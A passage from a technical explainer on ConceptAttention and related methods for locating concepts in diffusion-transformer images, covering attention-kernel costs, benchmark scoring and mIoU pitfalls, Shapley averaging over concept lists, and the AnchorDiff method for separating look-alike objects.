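With a running average, the user can't later check which layer caused a strange patch in the map. Saving the dot products of every layer and step takes only 1.6 MB and makes this check possible. It also lets the user try the scores without the softmax, or apply the softmax to fewer concepts. Keeping the dot products of each head separately raises the total to only 39 MB. The full output vectors are necessary only for methods that compare patches with one another, such as GramCol, and even those can often process one layer at a time.

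### Fused attention kernels

Another drawback of saving attention weights is that most programs no longer produce them in a form that can be saved. *FlashAttention* (2022) describes how the standard method writes the full matrix of scores to the GPU's main memory, reads it back for the softmax, writes the matrix of weights, and reads that back to combine the values. These transfers often take longer than the arithmetic.

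FlashAttention instead carries out the whole operation in one fused kernel. The kernel loads a block of queries, keys and values into the GPU's small, fast on-chip memory, computes the scores for that block, adds their contribution to the output and discards them. Softmax divides by a sum over the whole row, which isn't available until the kernel has processed every block, so the kernel keeps a running sum and divides at the end.

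The earlier example of the prompt token "cat" shows why this works. Its scores for the fur patch, the blue patch, "cat" and "sky" are 0.707, 0, 1.414 and 0 after division by √2. Suppose the kernel processes the patches first and the words second:

| Block | Sum of exponentials | Values weighted by exponentials |
|---|---|---|
| Fur and blue patches | 2.03 + 1 = 3.03 | (2.00, 4.06) |
| "Cat" and "sky" | 4.11 + 1 = 5.11 | (8.11, 12.34) |
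| Both | 8.14 | (10.11, 16.40) |

Dividing the last vector by 8.14 gives (1.24, 2.01), the same attention output vector as before, although the kernel never held all four weights at once. (Real kernels also subtract the largest score so far, so that the exponentials don't become too large.)

ConceptAttention works well with fused kernels because they return the pat output vectors it uses. The concepts' own attention is small enough to compute with or without fusion, since its weights take up only about 1 MB per layer even when unfused.

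Methods that read attention weights have to recover them, most simply by switching the layers of interest back to standard attention. In Flux, each switched layer then writes and reads two matrices of about 1 GB each, which adds about 4 GB of memory traffic, or 2 milliseconds on an A100. Switching ten layers adds 20 milliseconds to each step, or around 3 percent. A switched layer also needs up to 2 GB of temporary memory, or twice that if the program computes the softmax using four bytes per number. If the model already nearly fills the GPU, the extra memory is likely to be a bigger problem than the extra time.

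*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026), which traces the text of vision-language models back to parts of an image, runs standard attention in the layers that relate text to the image and FlashAttention in those that handle only text. To save memory on long outputs, it prioritizes weights from layers 11 to 20, which contributed most to its results.

Recomputing only the weights for the word of interest takes less computation. For a text-to-image map, the program compares the word's query with all 4,608 keys and applies softmax, which takes about 14 million multiplications per layer. An image-to-text map takes more computation because each patch's weight on the word also depends on that patch's scores for all the other keys.

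The fused kernel has already computed the missing sum. According to *Sparse Attention for Video Generation Acceleration via Growing Sparsity and Reduced Search* (2026), FlashAttention keeps the logarithm of the sum of exponentials for each row, and the paper uses these logarithms to judge which blocks of attention matter. In the example, the sum is 8.14 and its logarithm is 2.097. The score of "cat" for itself is 1.414, so its weight is e^(1.414 − 2.097) = 0.505, as before. If the kernel makes these logarithms available, a program can recover one word's image-to-text map in Flux with about 13 million multiplications per layer, without building the full matrix.

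### What the extensions cost

AnchorDiff finds one patch for a concept and spreads its score to related patches. Zhang and Zhang report that this takes about 0.52 seconds per concept on an RTX 4090, a consumer GPU, including extracting the attention and 160 rounds of spreading. They ran the method on Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5 but give a single time, so their figure isn't directly comparable with those for Flux.

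The spreading itself probably accounts for little of that half-second. Each round multiplies 4,096 scores by a 4,096×4,096 matrix, so 160 rounds take 2.7 billion multiplications, less than half a percent of the work in one dual-stream layer of Flux. Building the matrix takes more work, because comparing every pair of patches by their attention weights requires 69 billion multiplications.

AnchorDiff also runs the network twice at the step it reads, once to record the attention among patches and once to add the concept tokens. One pass should be enough, because concept tokens don't change the patches. Several concepts could also share the passes and the matrix, so mapping five concepts could take less than five times the 0.52 seconds for one.

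A second pass is practical at a single step, but running one at every step takes too long. *Concept Guidance* (2026), which controls a concept by adding a prediction made with one layer skipped, reports that its method adds 12.4 seconds on FLUX.1-dev with A100s. *SHIFT* measured 13.33 seconds for a 28-step run of the same model on the same type of GPU, so the extra predictions take nearly as long as generating another picture.

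Baniecki and colleagues average a concept's score over subsets of the concept list, using the last ten of the 19 dual-stream layers. A list of 24 concepts has 2²⁴ (16.8 million) subsets, and running Flux once for each at 0.6 seconds a pass would take almost four months. Instead, they run the model once, save the dot products and repeat only the softmax, which takes seconds on an H100, a newer data-centre GPU.

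The program saves further time by averaging the dot products over the ten layers before the softmax, so each subset needs one softmax instead of ten. Scoring every subset at once would produce 3.3 TB of results, so the program works in batches. A batch of 1,000 subsets takes about 200 MB, and the program moves Flux off the GPU to make room.

The single pass is an approximation because the saved dot products come from concept tokens that attended to the whole list. A score computed without "fox" can still contain some of the influence of "fox" on "dog", and removing it would require running the concept tokens again for each subset. Averaging before the softmax also lets layers with long vectors dominate, as in the earlier example with scores of 0.56 and 0.98.

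### Mapping an existing photograph

Making the map during image generation adds little computation because the model is already running. To map an existing photograph, the user has to load and run the generator just for the map.

Memory is often a larger obstacle than time. FLUX.1 has about 12 billion weights, which take up 24 GB at two bytes each, as much as all the memory of an RTX 4090. The T5 encoder takes nearly 10 GB more, though a program can remove it from the GPU after encoding the prompt and concepts. FLUX.2 and the language model it uses as a text encoder have 56 billion weights in total, which take up 112 GB. *Training-Free Image Editing with Visual Context Integration and Concept Alignment* (2026) reports that FLUX.2 does not fit into the 80 GB of an H100, so its experiments move the text encoder off the GPU after encoding the prompt. The remaining 32 billion weights take up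 64 GB.

ConceptAttention can use even less time and memory in Flux.1 by skipping the last 38 of the model's 57 layers. The map comes from the first 19, the dual-stream layers. A photograph at a single noise level needs only one pass, and the program discards the network's prediction, so it can stop after the nineteenth layer without changing the map. This removes about two thirds of the computation and would reduce a pass of 0.6 seconds on an A100 to about 0.2 seconds. The program also doesn't have to load the remaining single-stream layers, so it needs only about 13 GB of weights.

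Stopping after layer 19 doesn't work with inversion, which needs the network's full prediction at each step. Reaching the midpoint of a 28-step schedule takes 14 full passes, or nearly 7 seconds at the speed *SHIFT* measured for FLUX.1-dev. Zhang and Zhang's 0.52 seconds seems to exclude inversion, since they list only the extraction and the spreading. Averaging over several random noise samples takes less computation per pass, because each pass can still stop after layer 19.

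Running a full pass on each of the 4,276 photographs in ImageNet-Segmentation would take about 43 minutes on one A100, at 0.6 seconds per photograph. *Attention (as Discrete-Time Markov) Chains* (2025), which segments images by following attention weights over several steps, reports around 50 GPU hours per segmentation experiment with Flux, and about 1,500 hours in total. If one experiment covers the whole dataset, that is about 42 seconds per photograph. The experiments used a mixture of older and newer GPUs, so the method can't account for all of the difference. Someone planning to compare many layers and settings should still time a few photographs first.

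## Measuring whether the map is in the right place

Most tests of ConceptAttention compare its maps with human-drawn outlines of objects in photographs, because large collections of these outlines already exist. The scores depend heavily on how each group ran the competing methods and calculated mIoU.

### The standard test

Helbling and colleagues follow a procedure that Chefer, Gur and Wolf introduced in 2021 for vision transformers, networks that process an image as a grid of patches. The tester gives the method a photograph and the name of the object in it, marks every patch that scores above the map's mean, and compares the marked area with the outline a person drew around the object. Researchers still use the procedure; *Training Vision Transformers to Focus* (2026), for example, applies it to compare training methods.

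The main dataset is ImageNet-Segmentation, whose 4,276 photographs mostly show one central object. The second, PascalVOC 2012, has outlines for 20 classes, such as "train" and "bicycle". Helbling and colleagues used 930 of its photographs that contain a single labelled class, and a "multi-class" split of 1,449. PascalVOC's whole validation set also has 1,449 photographs, so if the 930 come from it, almost two thirds of those in the "multi-class" split contain only one labelled class.

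"Multi-class" can also mean different tasks. Helbling and colleagues label each patch with its highest-scoring concept, so a method has to tell a horse from its rider. *Training Vision Transformers to Focus* merges all the labelled objects into a single foreground, so a method only has to separate the horse and rider from the background.

### ConceptAttention's results

The table gives Helbling and colleagues' main results as percentages. TransInterp and TextSpan produce maps from CLIP, and DINO is an image model trained without text.

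| Method | ImageNet-Segmentation, accuracy | ImageNet-Segmentation, mIoU | PascalVOC one class, mIoU | PascalVOC one class, mean average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptAttention, Flux | 83.07 | 71.04 | 76.45 | 90.19 |
| DINO | 81.97 | 69.44 | 64.33 | 88.90 |
| DAAM, SDXL | 78.47 | 64.56 | 55.95 | 88.34 |
| TransInterp, CLIP | 79.70 | 61.95 | 57.08 | 86.74 |
| Cross-attention, Flux | 74.92 | 59.90 | 54.77 | 89.08 |
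| TextSpan, CLIP | 75.21 | 54.50 | 56.24 | 84.79 |
| DAAM, Stable Diffusion 2 | 64.52 | 47.62 | 45.01 | 83.04 |

ConceptAttention has the highest score in every column. The preprint compares it with 11 other methods, and the abstract of the published version gives the number as 15.

On single-class PascalVOC, ConceptAttention beats Flux's cross-attention by 22 points of mIoU but only 1 point of mean average precision. As on ImageNet-Segmentation, the cross-attention maps probably score poorly on mIoU because their mean value is a poor cut-off.

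On the multi-class split, where ConceptAttention scored 51.39 percent and Flux's cross-attention 27.04, TextSpan reached 38.10 and DAAM with SDXL only 10.97.

### An mIoU that repeats the accuracy

Helbling and colleagues report mIoU because accuracy alone is "an insufficient metric" when the background fills most of the picture. But on ImageNet-Segmentation, their mIoU contains no more information than their accuracy. For ConceptAttention, DINO, DAAM and Flux's cross-attention, it matches this formula to within 0.01 points:

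mIoU = accuracy / (2 − accuracy)

Pooling the two classes means adding the foreground and background intersections, adding their unions, and dividing the first sum by the second. If a share a of N pixels is correct, the intersections add up to aN. A correct pixel belongs to one union and a wrong pixel to both, so the unions add up to aN + 2(1 − a)N = (2 − a)N. The pooled intersection over union is therefore a / (2 − a). For ConceptAttention, a is 0.8307, which gives 0.8307 / 1.1693 = 0.7104.

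The usual definition averages the two classes' IoUs, which can give a very different result from pooling them. In the earlier example of a small cat on Flux's grid, with 30 of 4,096 patches wrong, the average was about 0.75, while pooling gives 4,066 / 4,126 = 0.985. A large background inflates the pooled figure just as it inflates accuracy.

The figures for TransInterp and TextSpan don't fit the formula, perhaps because they come from earlier papers that averaged the two classes. Pooling the classes would raise TransInterp from 61.95 to 66.3 percent and cut ConceptAttention's lead over it from 9 points to 5. ConceptAttention would still come first because it has the highest accuracy. The PascalVOC figures don't fit the formula either, so mIoU adds information there.

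### The same baselines in another paper

Zhang and Zhang ran many of the same methods on ImageNet-Segmentation. The table compares the two sets of results, in percent.

| Method | Accuracy, Helbling and colleagues | Accuracy, Zhang and Zhang | mIoU, Helbling and colleagues | mIoU, Zhang and Zhang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 81.97 | 81.76 | 69.44 | 69.14 |
| TransInterp | 79.70 | 78.43 | 61.95 | 64.51 |
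| DAAM, SDXL | 78.47 | 82.33 | 64.56 | 69.97 |
| DAAM, Stable Diffusion 2 | 64.52 | 83.78 | 47.62 | 72.09 |
| ConceptAttention | 83.07 (Flux) | 83.75 (SD3.5) | 71.04 (Flux) | 72.04 (SD3.5) |
| OVAM | – | 83.88 | – | 72.24 |
| DINOv2 with registers | – | 84.21 | – | 73.24 |
| AnchorDiff, SD3.5 | – | 85.46 | – | 77.29 |

The two groups report similar scores for DINO, so they probably used the same photographs and outlines. For TransInterp, Zhang and Zhang report lower accuracy but higher mIoU than Helbling and colleagues, as one would expect if Zhang and Zhang pooled the classes and Helbling and colleagues' figure is an average.

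The calculation can't explain the results for DAAM with Stable Diffusion 2, because its accuracy also differs by 19 points between the two groups' tests. The groups must have run the method differently, perhaps with different prompts, noise levels or preparation of the photographs. In Helbling and colleagues' test, SDXL scores 17 points of mIoU higher than Stable Diffusion 2, but in Zhang and Zhang's it scores 2 points lower.

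In Zhang and Zhang's table, OVAM is 0.1 points more accurate than ConceptAttention, and DINOv2 with registers (a later version of DINO with extra tokens) is 0.5 points more accurate. A difference as small as OVAM's could be random noise. *RefAM* (2025), which finds the object that a phrase describes, repeated a test on 500 phrases with five random seeds and found a standard deviation of 1 point of mIoU. If the errors are independent, the equivalent standard deviation for 4,276 photographs would be about 0.3 points.

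AnchorDiff's lead is larger but probably overstated. Of the 21 baseline rows in Zhang and Zhang's results, 20 follow the pooled formula (DINOv2 with registers is the exception), but AnchorDiff's rows do not. Its accuracy of 85.46 percent corresponds to a pooled mIoU of 74.6 percent, not the reported 77.29 percent. Zhang and Zhang may have calculated AnchorDiff's mIoU for each photograph and then averaged the scores. If two photographs have accuracies of 1 and 0.7, pooling them gives 0.85 / 1.15 = 0.74, while averaging their separate scores gives (1 + 0.54) / 2 = 0.77. AnchorDiff would still be the best method in the table with pooling, but its lead over ConceptAttention would fall from about 5 points of mIoU to 2.6.

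*RefAM* probably understates its lead over ConceptAttention in mIoU. It copies its baselines from Helbling and colleagues and reports an mIoU of 71.37 percent for its own method, just above ConceptAttention's 71.04. But its accuracy of 85.61 percent would give a pooled mIoU of 74.8. ConceptAttention still has the higher mean average precision, 90.45 percent compared with 87.94.

*RefAM* reads Flux's cross-attention rather than its output vectors. It adds function words, such as "the" and "with", to absorb attention from the background, then discards their maps. It also gives the model a caption of the photograph. These changes raise accuracy by 11 points over Helbling and colleagues' plain cross-attention maps, so much of the advantage of output vectors on this benchmark may come from a weak cross-attention baseline.

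### More classes and busier scenes

Chakraborty, Che and colleagues (2026), in *MAVISEG*, ran ConceptAttention on all 1,449 PascalVOC photographs and got an mIoU of 52.7 percent, close to Helbling and colleagues' 51.39. They also tested it on five other benchmarks. The table gives mIoU in percent. The last two columns show results for ConceptAttention (CA) and *Seg4Diff* with their refinement method, MAVISEG, added.

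| Benchmark | Classes | TextSpan | *Seg4Diff* | CA | CA + MAVISEG | *Seg4Diff* + MAVISEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PascalVOC | 20 and background | 43.4 | 46.7 | 52.7 | 57.4 | 53.2 |
| Pascal-Context | 59 | 42.1 | 48.4 | 44.6 | 50.6 | 53.8 |
| ADE20K | 150 | 32.4 | 35.0 | 22.2 | 24.6 | 37.3 |
| Cityscapes | 19 | 23.5 | 26.0 | 19.0 | 23.1 | 29.8 |
| COCO-Object | 80 and background | 30.8 | 31.1 | 31.3 | 33.2 | 35.6 |
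| COCO-Stuff | 27 | 27.0 | 29.4 | 30.8 | 35.7 | 33.8 |

ConceptAttention's advantage does not hold on ADE20K, which has 150 classes, or on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes. On both datasets, it does worse than TextSpan and *Seg4Diff*, and it stays behind TextSpan even with MAVISEG's refinement.

The patch grid limits the scores on Cityscapes. Each patch covers 32×16 pixels of the original photograph, so thin objects are often no wider than a patch. But *Seg4Diff* uses the same grid and scores 7 points higher than ConceptAttention, so the grid cannot explain the difference.

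DAAM ranks patches well but labels them badly. With SDXL, it had a mean average precision of 75.7 percent on PascalVOC, higher than ConceptAttention's 71.1, but an mIoU of only 5.9. Chakraborty and colleagues attribute this to scores that are not comparable between concepts. Suppose the map for "dog" scores 0.3 on the dog and 0.2 elsewhere, while the map for "sofa" scores 0.6 on the sofa and 0.4 elsewhere. Each map scores its own object highest, but "sofa" scores higher than "dog" on every patch, so even the dog's patches are labelled "sofa".

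Judging by the gains from MAVISEG's refinements, another common error is a map that is in the right place but incomplete. MAVISEG averages scores over three noise levels, compares patches with typical examples of each concept from 300 unlabelled photographs, and spreads scores between patches with similar vectors. Spreading alone raises ConceptAttention's mIoU on PascalVOC from 52.7 to 56.4 percent, which is most of the total gain. With all three refinements, trains gain 11 points and buses 9, but bicycles gain only 0.2 and potted plants lose about 1. Chakraborty and colleagues explain that spreading fills holes inside solid objects, whereas thin objects have little interior to fill.

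### What the standard test leaves out

The human labels supply the object's name, but on ImageNet-Segmentation a method can score nearly as well without it. DINO's maps don't depend on any word, yet they come within 1.6 points of ConceptAttention's mIoU, because in most of these photographs the named object is also the most prominent one. A high score on this benchmark shows that a map can separate an object from its background, but not that the map depends on the word.

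The single-class PascalVOC photographs are more informative, since ConceptAttention leads DINO by 12 points on them. The multi-class split is even more informative, although the tester still has to supply a list of concepts. When Baniecki and colleagues added concepts to the list, ConceptAttention's mIoU was 64.5 percent for single concepts and 47.6 percent for multiple concepts.

Segmentation scores also depend on both whether the map points to the right object and whether it covers the whole object. A map that highlights only a dog's face might locate the dog correctly but would have a low IoU. Zhang and Zhang found an extreme example in images of similar-looking objects. When they took the attention from each concept token to the image patches in Stable Diffusion 3.5, the highest-scoring patch lay on the correct object in 90 percent of cases, but the whole map's mIoU within the labelled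 objects was only 30 percent.

A pointing test, which checks only whether the highest score falls on the right object, can change the ranking of methods. *RefAM* ran this test on videos, with phrases as queries. Cross-attention succeeded 68.9 percent of the time, compared with 64.8 percent for attention output vectors. This comparison used the words of the phrase instead of ConceptAttention's usual list of one-word concepts, so it tests the choice of vectors but not the complete method.

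The human outlines are sometimes imperfect. In one example from Helbling and colleagues, the annotator included the area between a dog's ears and its body, while ConceptAttention left it out. They see this as a sign that the task is ambiguous. Such disagreements lower a map's score even when its outline is reasonable.

### Tests on generated images

The largest omission is that scoring the map on photographs doesn't test its original purpose, which is to show where a concept appears as the model generates an image. Maps made during generation could be more or less accurate than those scores suggest.

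A direct test would save the maps from the same run that produced the image. People would outline the objects without seeing the maps or relying on the prompt, since the model may have left out something the prompt asked for. They would also outline objects the prompt did not mention, because being able to query these is one of ConceptAttention's main advantages. Having two people outline each image would show how much of the error comes from ambiguous boundaries.

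Some tests on generated images, including the earlier tests of DAAM and OVAM, used U-Nets. They don't show how accurate ConceptAttention's maps are, because ConceptAttention uses different vectors and a different type of model.

Zhang and Zhang's dataset of 1,272 images comes closer, because it includes pictures generated by FLUX.1-dev and by Seedream 3.0 and 4.0, as well as photographs from the web. A vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL, located each object, another model, SAM2, drew the outlines, and people checked the results. But Zhang and Zhang read their maps from Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5, which made none of these images. Their test therefore shows how the methods handle generated pictures, but not whether a map matches the process that created the picture.

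An experiment that needs little compute could link the two kinds of test. One could generate images with Flux and save the maps at t = 0.5, then add fresh noise to the finished images and run the model again at the same noise level to get a second set of maps. One could then score both sets against the same outlines. Similar scores would suggest that results from photographs are a reasonable guide to maps made during generation.

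If the maps from generation scored lower, this might be because objects moved after the halfway point. The model's prediction can help check this. In the formula z_t = (1 − t)x₀ + tε, the direction from image to noise is ε − x₀, so subtracting t times the predicted direction from z_t gives the model's current estimate of the finished image. The autoencoder can turn this estimate into a picture, and one could then score the map against outlines of the objects in it.

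## Maps that shift with the concept list, mark look-alikes or mark absent objects

A method that scores well on thousands of photographs can still give a misleading map of a single picture. The map for "cat" may change when the user adds "dog" to the concept list, extend onto a similar animal, or outline a dog in a picture with no cats. Papers published in 2026 measured each of these errors and proposed partial remedies.

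### How the list changes a score

In the earlier example with three patches, "cat" scored 0.88 on the first patch when the only other concept was "sky". Suppose the user adds "dog", with the output vector (0.9, 0.1). The first patch's dot products with "cat", "dog" and "sky" are then 2, 1.8 and 0, so the score for "cat" falls to 7.39 / (7.39 + 6.05 + 1) = 0.51.

| Patch | "Cat" against "sky" | "Cat" against "sky" and "dog" |
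|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0.88 | 0.51 |
| (1, 1) | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| (0, 2) | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Mean | 0.50 | 0.32 |

The patches and the vector for "cat" are the same in both columns, but the mask changes. The middle patch's score goes from exactly the mean to slightly above it, so a cut-off at the mean marks two patches as cat instead of one. Someone who maps two pictures with different concept lists could mistake this change for a difference between the pictures.

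The ratio between two concepts' scores depends only on the difference between their dot products, so on the first patch "cat" scores 7.4 times as high as "sky" with or without "dog". In a real model, however, adding "dog" can also change the dot products, because Helbling and colleagues let the concept tokens attend to one another. A user can separate the two effects by saving the dot products from both runs. If those for "cat" and "sky" are the same, the softmax alone changed their scores.

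Baniecki and colleagues call this dependence on context ConceptAttention's main limitation and note that Helbling and colleagues discuss it themselves in Section 5.5 of the published paper. It has little effect on the ImageNet-Segmentation results, where the concept list always contained one target and the same few background concepts.

### Choosing background concepts

Removing every other concept from the list is not a solution, because segmentation becomes less accurate. When Zhang and Zhang ran ConceptAttention on ImageNet-Segmentation with Stable Diffusion 3.5, mIoU was 55.24 percent with the target alone and 72.04 percent with background concepts. With Stable Diffusion 3, the figures were 54.71 and 68.75 percent.

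A softmax over a single concept gives every patch the same score, so it is unclear what the softmax ran over in the single-concept test. Dropping the softmax recovers only 3 to 4 points, so the user has to choose which competing concepts to list.

Background concepts can only compete where they match something in the picture. If the list for a photograph of a boat contains "grass" and "sky" but not "water", the lake may match "boat" better than anything else on the list. The map will then probably cover the object and one whole region around it, and the remedy is to add that region's name to the list. Baniecki and colleagues used "background", "floor", "grass", "tree" and "sky" for every photograph, which is convenient for a benchmark but leaves out water, roads and walls.

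A background concept can also lower the target's score on the patches they share. If the user asks about "tree" while "tree" is already on the fixed list, the two tokens get identical vectors and split the score, so neither can exceed 0.5. Near-synonyms such as "lawn" and "grass" would have a similar effect. For comparing pictures, it is safest to use one list that covers all their backgrounds and contains nothing too close in meaning to the target.

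### Averaging over shorter lists

Sometimes a user does want to ask about twenty objects at once. Baniecki and colleagues reduce the effect of a long list by rescoring each concept against many shorter lists and averaging the results. They weight the average with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort by giving each participant the average amount they would add to all the groups they could join.

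Here the participants are the concepts, and the "proceeds" are the score for one concept, i, at one patch. If i is missing from the list, its score is zero, so its arrival always contributes its whole score. With d concepts and a vector z of their dot products with the patch, the averaged score is

φ_i = Σ_S softmax_{S ∪ {i}}(z)_i / (d · C(d − 1, |S|))

where S runs over all subsets of the other concepts, |S| is the size of the subset, and C(d − 1, |S|) is the number of subsets of that size. In other words, one averages the scores among lists of the same length, and then averages over lengths. The background concepts stay in the softmax every time and don't count towards d.

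In the example, "sky" is the background concept, and "cat" and "dog" are the participants. On the first patch, "cat" scores 0.88 when it is listed with only "sky" and 0.51 when "dog" is added, for an average of 0.70. The averages for the middle and last patches are 0.42 and 0.11. The cut-off is the mean of the three averages, 0.41, so the middle patch is still just above it. Averaging has roughly halved the change in the scores, but the mask is the same as before.

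The effect is clearer with a longer list. Suppose nine other concepts match the first patch exactly as well as "cat" does. The plain softmax then gives "cat" 0.10, and the Shapley average gives it 0.27. Both are far below 0.88, so the averaged score still depends on the list, though less strongly than the plain softmax does.

The same calculation can identify which concept is responsible for a change. Baniecki and colleagues define the influence of one concept on another's score, again averaged over subsets. With only two participants, the influence of "dog" on "cat" is the score with "dog" minus the score without it, or −0.37, −0.17 and −0.02 on the three patches. A map of these values shows where "dog" lowered the score for "cat". As long as the dot products stay fixed, no influence can be positive, because adding a term to the softmax's denominator can only lower the other scores.

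Baniecki and colleagues tested Shapley averaging with FLUX.1-schnell on PascalVOC and COCO, using an empty prompt. They listed all the PascalVOC classes at once, and the same number of COCO classes. Figures are percentages, and "averaged" means that Shapley averaging was used.

| Photographs | Accuracy, plain | Accuracy, averaged | mIoU, plain | mIoU, averaged | Mean average precision, plain | Mean average precision, averaged |
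|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PascalVOC, one object | 83.2 | 90.3 | 64.5 | 76.8 | 87.8 | 90.8 |
| PascalVOC, several | 61.2 | 80.3 | 47.6 | 55.3 | 62.2 | 66.3 |
| COCO, one object | 85.2 | 88.9 | 65.6 | 72.0 | 89.9 | 90.9 |
| COCO, several | 57.2 | 70.6 | 35.0 | 39.0 | 42.3 | 43.9 |

Averaging improves every figure and makes the results steadier. As Baniecki and colleagues added concepts, the plain scores fell on average, while the averaged scores stayed level or rose. Turning off attention among the concepts widened the gap between the two methods. That attention may therefore partly protect ConceptAttention against long concept lists, although the experiment doesn't show how.

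For photographs of one object, Shapley averaging raises mIoU on PascalVOC by 12 points but mean average precision by only 3. It therefore changes the ranking of patches much less than it changes which patches score above the mean. A user who wants to locate a single object could also run the softmax over only the dot products for that object and the background concepts. This is the shortest concept list in the Shapley average, and using it alone removes the softmax's dependence on other objects.

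The gains on photographs with several objects need a different explanation, because each patch in those photographs gets the name of its highest-scoring concept. If "cat" has a higher dot product than "dog" at a patch, it also has a higher Shapley average, because it scores higher than "dog" in every list that contains both, and higher than "dog" would against any set of competitors that excludes both. The averaging therefore can't correct a patch where the model confuses two listed objects.

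The Shapley average can, however, change a patch's label from the background to an object. Suppose a patch has dot products of 1.6 with "cat", 1.5 with "dog" and 1.7 with "sky". The plain softmax gives 0.33, 0.30 and 0.37, so the patch gets the label "sky". The Shapley average raises "cat" to 0.40. If "sky" keeps its plain score of 0.37, the label changes to "cat", even though the patch has a higher dot product with "sky".

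This would fit the results, since accuracy rises much more than mIoU. Accuracy in these tests counts only the pixels of listed objects, while mIoU also counts background wrongly marked as an object. Part of the gain could also come from averaging the dot products over layers before the softmax, which Baniecki and colleagues do to save time. Their test doesn't separate the two explanations.

### Spilling onto look-alikes

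A long list can include the object that causes confusion, but this may not help if the model represents the words for the two objects in nearly the same way. In the three-patch example, "cat" scores higher than "dog" on any patch whose first number is larger than its second, because the difference between their vectors is (0.1, −0.1). A patch of dog fur with the output vector (1.8, 0.2) has a dot product of 1.80 with "cat" and 1.64 with "dog", so it gets the label "cat" even with both animals on the list.

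Zhang and Zhang call this spilling of scores onto similar objects "concept leakage". They measured it on their dataset of 1,272 images, each showing two or three easily confused objects, such as an apple, a tomato and an orange, or a lion, a tiger and a leopard. With one query per object, the dataset gives 2,842 queries, which implies that 974 images show two objects and 298 show three.

They evaluate only the area inside the labelled objects. They report mIoU, mean average precision, and the share of a map's total score in that area that falls on the wrong objects. If the map for "apple" has a total score of 60 on the apple and 20 on the tomato, this share is 25 percent. The table gives results in percent. All methods use Stable Diffusion 3.5 except DAAM, which uses Stable Diffusion 2.

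| Method | mIoU | Mean average precision | Accuracy | Share on wrong objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAAM | 27.10 | 71.03 | 47.02 | 44.08 |
| Raw cross-attention | 28.37 | 88.06 | 65.97 | 28.45 |
| ConceptAttention | 39.97 | 88.73 | 59.28 | 26.36 |
| *Seg4Diff* | 46.57 | 84.22 | 69.19 | 19.08 |
| AnchorDiff | 68.85 | 89.38 | 89.97 | 12.21 |

ConceptAttention's mIoU is very low for this test. A mask that covered all the labelled objects would average about 45 percent, because the objects' shares of the labelled area add up to 1 in each image and there are 2,842 queries for 1,272 images. ConceptAttention scores lower than that, so its masks must miss parts of the right object as well as cover parts of the wrong one.

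ConceptAttention's mean average precision, however, is within 1 point of AnchorDiff's. ConceptAttention usually gives the right object higher scores than its look-alikes, but the mean score is a poor cut-off for separating them. Suppose the concept is "apple". An apple covers 10 of 100 patches and scores 0.9, a tomato covers another 10 and scores 0.4, and the rest score 0.05. The mean is 0.17, so the mask includes both fruits and the IoU inside them is 0.5. The average precision is still perfect, and any cut-off between 0.4 and 0.9 would mark only the apple.

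Unequal brightness on two similar objects is therefore a sign of leakage, which the user can often correct by raising the cut-off. The user can also map each look-alike and compare the results. If the maps for "apple" and "tomato" both peak on the same fruit, changing the cut-off won't help.

### Growing a map from one patch

AnchorDiff, Zhang and Zhang's own method, keeps only the most reliable part of a concept's map and then works out the object's extent from the attention among patches. It has four steps:

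1. Take the attention from the concept token to the patches, averaged over all layers, and find the patch with the highest weight.
2. Compare every pair of patches by the pattern of their attention weights over the whole picture, and keep a link between them only if their similarity is in the top 2 percent.
3. Give each link that remains a strength equal to the cosine similarity of the two patches' attention output vectors.
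4. Start with a score of 1 on the chosen patch and 0 elsewhere, and pass the score along the links 160 times.

In the last step, each patch divides its score among its links in proportion to their strength. If Ŵ contains the strengths, scaled so that each row adds up to 1, and s the scores, each round computes

s ← Ŵᵀs

AnchorDiff then rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1 and marks every patch above the mean.

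The second step is necessary because patches on two look-alikes have output vectors almost as similar as patches on the same object. Links within an object were about 1.2 times as strong as links between look-alikes. After Zhang and Zhang set the weaker links to zero, the average similarity was 10.14 percent within an object and 0.04 percent between look-alikes, a ratio of about 250.

For example, suppose an image has two patches on an apple and one on a tomato. The output similarity is 0.8 between the two apple patches and 0.7 between the tomato patch and each apple patch, and every patch has a link of strength 1 to itself. The score starts on the first apple patch.

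| Rounds | First apple patch | Second apple patch | Tomato patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, all links | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Many, all links | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| 1, links to the tomato removed | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0 |
| Many, links to the tomato removed | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

With all the links in place, the score spreads until the tomato has nearly as much as the apple. Removing the links to the tomato confines the score to the apple, which it covers evenly.

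Zhang and Zhang showed that the second step matters by removing parts of the method on Stable Diffusion 3.5. When they kept the weak links, mIoU fell from 68.85 to 11.97 percent. When they instead dropped the output similarities, giving all remaining links equal strength, it fell only to 67.63 percent. The output vectors, which are the basis of ConceptAttention, therefore contribute about 1 point, and nearly all of the separation between look-alikes comes from the patterns of attention weights.

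The number of rounds matters because some links between objects remain. A 64×64 grid has 16.8 million ordered pairs of patches, so keeping the top 2 percent leaves each patch about 82 links on average. That is too few to connect every patch of a large object directly, so the score needs many rounds to spread across it. But given enough rounds, the score also spreads through any stray link to a neighbouring object, and eventually its distribution no longer depends on which of the connected patches it started from. Zhang and Zhang found that mIoU rose until about 160 rounds and then slowly fell, while the share on wrong objects kept rising.

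The choice of layers for the links matters even more. With a single layer of Stable Diffusion 3.5, mIoU ranged from 14 to 61 percent. Zhang and Zhang say they use layers 10 and 23, but their detailed results give 67.25 percent for that pair and 68.85 percent for layers 23 and 31, so the headline figure must come from the second pair. Layers 23 and 31 are therefore the better choice for reproducing the method.

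AnchorDiff compared these layers on the same images it used for its main results, which works in its favour. That can't explain its whole lead over *Seg4Diff*, because 27 of the 28 pairs tried from the eight best layers scored above *Seg4Diff*'s 46.57 percent. Choosing layers would be more of a concern in a new model, where a user without outlined images couldn't tell a good pair from a bad one.

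AnchorDiff depends entirely on the patch it starts from. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, this patch lay outside the right object in 277 of the 2,842 queries. When it lies on the look-alike tomato, the links that normally keep the score on the apple keep it on the tomato instead, and the map should cleanly outline the wrong fruit. That could be more misleading than ConceptAttention's smeared map, where the user can at least see high scores on both fruits. A sensible precaution would be to display the starting patch or check whether the second-highest peak lies on a different object.

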